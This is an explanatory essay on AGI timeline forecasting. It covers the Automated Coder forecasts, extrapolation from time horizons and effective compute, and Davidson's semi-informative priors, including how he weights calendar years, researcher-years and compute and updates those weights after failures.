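The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, uses effective compute as its unit instead. Its milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading AI company would keep even if keeping it meant losing all its human software engineers. Its model uses time horizons to estimate how much effective compute such a system needs, then forecasts when companies will have that much. If compute growth slows, the forecast date moves later, whereas an extrapolation over calendar time would not account for the slowdown.

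Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). The three had shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80%-reliability horizon he thought the milestone required from three years of human work to one.

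By August the same group had doubts about the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Forecasters also disagree about whether horizons grow faster than exponentially in effective compute, so that each doubling of the horizon needs less compute than the last.

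The forecast depends on whether doubling times stay constant or shrink. Going from a 16-hour horizon to 2,000 hours, about a working year, takes seven doublings. At four months each, they take 2.3 years. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, they take 1.7 years, and the horizon becomes infinite after 3.3 years. Existing data cover too few doublings at the top of the range to tell these curves apart.

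The group now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they estimate how quickly the excess over 1 doubles. They then estimate when uplift will reach the level of an Automated Coder, and use that date to set the effective compute required for one. They also tried AI revenue as a measure. The new methods made their forecasts only slightly earlier.

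### Why steady growth hides the difference

All these axes fit the past about equally well, and the algebra shows why. Let H be the time horizon and t the date, and suppose that log H rises in a straight line:

log H = a + bt

If compute C also grows at a steady rate, then log C = c + gt. Solving this for t and substituting gives

log H = (a − bc/g) + (b/g) log C

This is also a straight line, with exactly the same fit. The same substitution works for total research, spending, or anything else that has grown exponentially over the period. A forecaster gets the same date from any of them, as long as every input keeps growing at its old rate.

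The axes separate when one input slows. Take the seven doublings from 16 to 2,000 hours again, with a doubling every four months until now, and suppose that either training compute or the research workforce stops growing today. The waits below, in years, again come from new calculations:

| Horizon extrapolated against | All inputs keep growing | Training compute stops growing | Workforce stops growing |
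|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Effective compute | 2.3 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| Total research, growing 11% a year | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Total research, doubling every year | 2.3 | 2.3 | 5.8 |

The effective-compute row assumes that algorithms keep improving threefold a year regardless of the other inputs. The last two rows differ only in whether researchers include the whole field or just the staff of fast-growing companies. If hiring stops, the total for a slow-growing field keeps rising almost as fast as before, while the total for a company that had been doubling it every year rises much more slowly.

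To tell which axis is right, a forecaster therefore needs a period in which the inputs diverged, and 2026 provided part of one. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, a measure of how badly each one predicts text before further training on tasks. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithmic measure OpenAI used fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Extrapolating the earlier trend by date would have missed this change.

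The largest training run does not explain the change either, as far as public figures show. Grok 4 remains the largest known run. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, under a fifth of Grok 4's compute. Davidson's compute count includes only new records, so none of these models would count as an attempt at AGI.

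The exceptions may matter, however. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), points out that "most" allows for exceptions such as Anthropic's largest models. He guesses that Claude Fable 5 used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would still be less than Grok 4. OpenAI published its losses without the compute behind each model, so nobody outside the company can plot them against FLOP.

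Grok 4 is evidence against measuring AI progress by the size of the largest training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspect that xAI lacked the algorithmic improvements its rivals had found by putting much of their compute into experiments.

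This fits the unit Davidson wanted but could not measure, which is all the compute that goes into AI research. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. This overstates research spending because it includes the cost of serving customers, but it grew while the record for a single run did not. *My picture of the present in AI* puts algorithmic progress at perhaps 60% to 80% of overall AI progress. If that is right, a count of record-breaking runs leaves out most of the progress in AI since 2025.

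Loss is an incomplete measure of that progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Two models with the same loss can therefore have very different capabilities, and a break in the loss curve may not match a break in capabilities.

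A slowdown in the growth of training compute may soon allow a cleaner test between training-run size and calendar time as units. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, and expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027 because developers will not want to wait much longer for a model. Unless developers add chips faster to compensate, compute growth would fall from fivefold to about threefold a year. If horizons and losses kept improving at the same pace through the slowdown, that would count against training-run size, and if they slowed in proportion, it would count against calendar time.

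Even then, compute and algorithms would be hard to separate, because some algorithms work only at scale. Epoch AI tested this on a small version of GPT-2, and contrasts layer normalisation, which helps models of every size, with multi-query attention, which saves memory but brings little benefit until models are large. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which one technique improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold in a run of 10²⁵. If many techniques behave like this, slower growth in compute would also slow measured algorithmic progress. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure progress every few months at close to their current scale. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

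## Does averaging over units remove the need to choose one?

The record since 2020 fits several units about equally well, so a forecaster could average the forecasts from each unit instead of picking one. Davidson does this twice. The first time, he gives calendar years, researcher-years and compute a third of the weight each. Their central estimates are 4%, 8% and 13%, which average to about 8%. The compute figure is slightly below his usual 15% because it allows for half a virtual success. Averaging the low and high estimates the same way gives a range of 1.5% to 16%.

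Three considerations could shift those weights. A unit that relies on speculative reasoning deserves less weight, which counts against compute. A unit that uses more information about the research effort deserves more, which counts against calendar years. Calendar years would deserve more weight if the forecaster already expected rapid growth in researchers and compute when choosing the 1/300, because the other units would then count that growth twice. Davidson tried to avoid this double counting, and finds the other two considerations about equally persuasive.

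### What goes into the 8%

The second average adds the possibility that AGI is impossible and lets the weights change as failures accumulate. Open Philanthropy published it as the report's overall result, with low and high versions:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
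| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| First-trial probability (one-year trials) | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| AGI by 2036 | 1.3% | 7.5% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5.3% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson rounds the forecasts for 2036 to 1%, 8% and 18%, and says he set the weights by intuition. The versions also differ in the date when failures start to count and in how fast researchers and spending grow. The central version splits its 30% weight on compute into 5% on the count that uses X = 5, 10% on the lifetime median and 15% on the evolution median.

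The working formula gives 7.3% for the central inputs, which matches the figure Davidson gives in a footnote. The formula can therefore show how much each choice contributes to the range. In the next table, the first four rows are new calculations and the last is from Davidson.

| Inputs moved away from the central version | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Weights only | 4.1% | 8.7% |
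| First-trial probability only | 4.7% | 10% |
| Weights and first-trial probability | 1.7% | 11% |
| All inputs | 1.3% | 18% |

The first-trial probability moves the forecast slightly more than the weights do, but neither alone brings it near 1%. At 1/1000 with the central weights, almost two thirds of the 4.7% comes from the lifetime and evolution compute medians, which Davidson took from biology without using the first-trial probability. A forecaster who thinks AGI is very hard therefore reaches 1% only by also giving compute no weight. At the high end, the two choices together raise the forecast only to 11%. The increase from 11% to 18% comes from starting the calendar and researcher counts in 2000 and expecting faster growth in researchers and spending.

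Davidson calculated in advance that another five years without AGI would lower the central estimate from 8.0% to 4.6%. Carrying the central weights forward to the end of 2026, using the actual growth in training compute and assuming a $100 billion run by 2036, also gives about 4.6%.

### Why failure has to change the weights

Davidson at first thought that a forecaster could keep the weights fixed, but he changed his mind because fixed weights are inconsistent. He illustrates this with a red button whose behavior depends on a hidden coin toss. Each press has an 80% chance of making a popping sound if the coin landed heads and a 1% chance if it landed tails. Before the first press, the chance of a pop is 40.5%. If that press is silent, the probability of heads falls from 50% to 17% by Bayes' theorem, and the chance of a pop on the next press falls to 14%.

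Evidence should change the weights on units with different forecasts. If one unit assigned an 80% chance to AGI arriving by 2020 and another assigned 1%, the absence of AGI by then should move most of the weight to the second.

Someone who never updates the weights they give to competing theories can lose money for certain. Suppose that under one theory each press of a button has a 50% chance of producing a pop, under another the button never pops, and Alex always gives the two theories equal weight. The chance of at least one pop in three presses is 7/8 under the first theory and zero under the second, so Alex's average is 44%. But Alex also gives each single press a 25% chance of a pop, however many silent presses came before it, and this implies a 58% chance of at least one pop in three. A bookmaker could buy a bet from Alex that pays $1 if there is a pop for 44 cents, then sell it back,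 one press at a time, for 58 cents. The same thing happens with AGI if a forecaster averages over units anew each year without changing their weights.

Davidson tests how much the updating matters by initially putting half the weight on calendar years, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, and half on a second rule. The compute rows assume that spending reaches $100 billion.

| Second rule | AGI by 2036, fixed weights | AGI by 2036, updated weights | Second rule's weight in 2020 |
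|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years, 11% growth, from 1956 | 6.1% | 5.9% | 44% |
| Compute, X = 5, from 1956 | 8.4% | 7.8% | 43% |
| Compute, lifetime median, from 1956 | 10% | 8.6% | 38% |
| Compute, X = 1, from 1956 | 13% | 8.3% | 23% |
| Researcher-years, 21% growth, from 2000 | 9.9% | 9.7% | 48% |
| Compute, evolution median, from 10²¹ FLOP | 13% | 14% | 55% |

The compute rule with X = 1 changes most because it had given AGI about a 76% chance of arriving by 2020, while the calendar rule had given it 18%. Because AGI did not arrive by 2020, the calendar rule's weight grows from 50% to 77%, and the average drops from 13% to 8.3%. With a late start, there is almost no update. The evolution rule gains weight because it had given AGI little chance of arriving by 2020.

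Updating therefore lowers the weight of rules that gave AGI a high probability of arriving by now, whatever unit they use. Three of the four compute rules in the table lose weight and the fourth gains, depending on when each starts counting and how early it predicted success. Someone who wants to keep a high compute forecast can do so by starting the count at 10²¹ FLOP. Half of the compute weight in Davidson's central version starts there, which is why updating lowers the central estimate only from 7.6% to 7.3%. By 2020 the weight on calendar years had risen from 30% to about 33%, researcher-years had fallen from 30% to 26%, compute had fallen from 30% to 28%, and impossibility had risen from 10% to 13%.

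The weight on impossibility grows with every failure, because failure is certain if AGI is impossible. As a result, raising the first-trial probability can lower the forecast. Davidson puts 20% on impossibility and the rest on the calendar count. When he raises the first-trial probability from 1/100 to 1/10, the weight on impossibility in 2020 rises from 29% to 67%, so the forecast for 2036 falls from 6.3% to 5.9%. He considers such large shifts a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

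### Would another framework change the answer?

Davidson also argues that the choice of framework matters little. He expects that using a different probability curve would change a forecaster's estimated chance of AGI by 2036 by less than a factor of 2, if the forecaster kept the same view of how hard AGI is, the same response to failure and the same forecasts of inputs.

His main evidence is the model in which AGI consists of several independent parts. He fixes the chance of success in the first 100 years at 25% and leaves open how many parts remain. The forecast for AGI by 2036 is then 4.2% with one part, 5.4% with two, and 6.9% with a hundred. When he instead sets the first-century chance to match a first-trial probability of 1/1000, the forecast rises from 1.5% to 2.9%, just inside the limit.

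Other curves pass the same test. A flat distribution over calendar years with 25% in the first century spans 400 years, and after 64 years without success it gives a 4.8% chance of success in the next 16. A log-normal distribution with the same 25% and a median of 300 years gives 4.5%, and a narrower one with a median of 150 years gives 7.5%. Davidson concedes that his argument is not watertight and names eleven distributions that someone might still try. His own model becomes one of them, the Lomax distribution, when the trials are very short.

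The test requires holding a long-run judgement fixed. The flat curve that held only the first-trial probability fixed, at 1/100, gave a forecast five times the usual model's.

All of these comparisons also use calendar time. Switching from calendar years to compute raises Davidson's central estimate from 4% to 15%, almost fourfold. Part of that increase comes from the late start, but even the compute count that starts in 1956 and uses the same 1/300 gives about 10%, more than twice the calendar figure. So the factor of 2 measures how much the shape of the curve matters once the forecaster has chosen a unit.

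Davidson allows one exception, a framework that picks out 2020 to 2036 as a period when AGI is unusually likely or unlikely. He thinks such a framework would be unreasonable for someone who is deeply uncertain, but his compute-based trial count comes close to being one. In the aggressive case, each year before 2036 contains more than three times as many trials as each year after it, because training compute grows that much faster until then. A forecaster with no view about compute would have no reason to favour those sixteen years.

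### What may the isolated forecaster know?

According to an appendix to Open Philanthropy's report, the person isolated since 1956 may use the record of other technologies, the view of most relevant experts that AGI is possible in principle, and past and projected numbers of researchers and amounts of compute. The person may not use anything about the methods or achievements of AI research, AI researchers' opinions about when AGI will arrive, or estimates of how much computation AGI will need.

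The last exclusion rules out the lifetime and evolution medians, which estimate what it excludes. They get 25 of the 30 percentage points of weight that the central version gives to compute, and they produce nearly half of its 7.3% forecast. Moving their weight to the X = 5 count lowers the forecast to 5.8%, but that count doesn't fully comply either, because X comes from an AI benchmark.

The objection is therefore that the units bring back the knowledge of AI that the exercise was supposed to leave out, in the form of assumptions about what to count. The objection is stronger for some units than for others.

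Using researcher-years as the trial unit depends on the claim from growth economics that φ is below 1. Most of the evidence for this claim dates from after 1956, but it concerns technology in general. If a forecaster may use the history of other technologies to arrive at 1/300, they may reasonably use the research returns of those technologies too.

Compute is harder to defend as a trial unit. The person in isolation is told how much the number of researchers and the compute in the largest system have grown, but these figures don't show which of the two brings AGI closer. The number of published papers and the electricity used by computers grew too. People came to focus on the largest training run because they saw what large neural networks could do, and that is an achievement of AI research. The aggressive spending forecast also reflects knowledge of such achievements.

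Davidson replies that he says so openly. He describes the belief that compute drives progress as an addition to what the person in isolation knows. He makes a similar addition when he assumes that AI would become a serious field that kept AGI as a central aim, which nobody could have known in 1956. He considers it a strength that the prior is only "semi-informative". Working on the report made him more suspicious of priors that appeal to simplicity or symmetry, and he recommends grounding a prior in comparisons with real cases wherever possible.

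Critics of the compute count must also propose another unit. Counting calendar years rests on a belief about how research works too, and that belief is less plausible than most of the alternatives. Without any such belief, there would be no basis for choosing a unit, just as there was no reason to prefer length over volume in the cube factory example.

These replies answer the charge that the belief is hidden, at least for readers who check the footnotes. Robin Hanson, an economist who reviewed the report before publication, contrasts two kinds of mathematical paper in his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020). In the ideal kind, the abstract and introduction state the assumptions, so a reader who trusts the mathematics can stop there. In the other, "key assumptions are scattered throughout the paper". The published summary lists the four main inputs and the weights,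 but the assumption that compute and research can stand in for each other at a constant rate appears only in a footnote, as does the admission that X falls outside the rules of the exercise.

Even with this openness, readers who follow Davidson's advice on Cotra's report would count some evidence twice. He lists the report among the evidence that could move readers away from the prior, and advises those who find it convincing to move towards its forecasts. But the central 8% already includes Cotra's figure for the computation done over evolution, with 15% of the weight, and uses Cotra's projections of prices and spending. Someone who plans to use Cotra's model separately can avoid this by starting from the calendar and researcher-year counts alone, which give 5% with the same 10% on impossibility.

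### Choosing the weights

Averaging over three units with equal weights still requires a choice, because someone has to decide which units to apply the principle of indifference to. Davidson could easily have chosen a different list, since he also considered the price of compute, total research compute and a combined unit. If he had included total research compute as a fourth unit and it had given 13%, the same as the largest run, equal weights would have given 9.5% instead of 8%. Leaving compute out of the original three would have given 6%.

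An academic who reviewed the report suspected that Davidson kept finding new relevant factors as he went on thinking, and expected that ten clever people would find more. Davidson accepted that the report probably leaves things out and said readers should treat its results as one perspective.

Some units also get zero weight before averaging. Davidson rejects absolute researcher-years as unreasonable, although he notes that a forecaster could give them some weight in a mixture. The version of that unit that gives a 78% chance of AGI by 2036 also gave an 80% chance by 2020, so updating cuts its weight sharply. Even so, giving it 10% of the initial weight raises the central estimate from 7.3% to 9.3%, a larger change than Davidson gets by replacing his central weights with his high ones.

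Averaging reduces error when the estimates go wrong for different reasons, but the three units are also not fully independent. In the central version, the calendar count, the researcher count and the X = 5 compute count all use the same 1/300, and together they hold 65% of the weight. If 25% was the wrong chance for the first century, all three are wrong in the same direction. A commenter on Epoch AI's summary also objected that a "first trial" has no sensible probability. Adding units doesn't answer this objection, because each unit needs its own first-trial probability or takes one from another unit.

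Averaging over units also assumes that AGI depends on only one of them, such as calendar time, researchers or compute, and that the forecaster does not know which. Assuming that only one hypothesis is right made sense for Cotra's three horizon lengths, despite Roodman's objection to averaging. It makes less sense for labour and compute, which AI research uses together. If both matter, every single-unit rule is wrong, and no amount of updating on failures will lead the forecaster to the right rule. The combined unit L^α C^(1−α) fits this case better, but the forecaster must then estimate α instead of choosing weights for the single-unit rules.

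Davidson credits two other reviewers, the philosopher Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, with linking his approach to reference classes, the groups of similar cases from which people estimate a probability. Every project belongs to many such groups, with different success rates, and the facts about the project do not determine which to use. Choosing a trial unit raises the same problem. A forecaster who has settled on ambitious technologies as the right group must still decide whether to compare AI with those technologies after the same number of years, the same growth in research or the same growth in equipment.

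Davidson's reply to Hájek and Strasser also discusses the objection that AI research is not a series of identical trials. His defence in the report is that the model does not need trials, but he still has to choose a unit, because a distribution over total effort needs a measure of effort.

A forecaster could also avoid averaging by keeping the units' forecasts separate until they have to make a decision. The reviewer who expected more factors recommends this, because a single probability doesn't show how little confidence the forecaster has in it. For example, a forecaster might give a 50% chance of heads both to a fair coin and to a coin they know nothing about. The reviewer would keep a weight on each forecast and choose the action with the smallest worst-case weighted regret, where regret is the loss compared with the best available action.

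In his response, Davidson gives an example in which preparing for AGI is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not preparing is worth 1 either way. AGI is near in one of five equally weighted forecasts and far away in the other four. Preparing is therefore worth 0.6 on average and not preparing is worth 1, so maximising expected value favours not preparing. But someone who prepares can lose at most 1 compared with the better choice, while someone who doesn't can lose 2, so the regret rule recommends preparing.

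Davidson used a single average because it was simplest, and he would welcome work on other rules. But the choice of units matters more under the regret rule. If the forecaster removes the one forecast of near-term AGI, the regret rule's advice changes to not preparing, while the average's advice stays the same.
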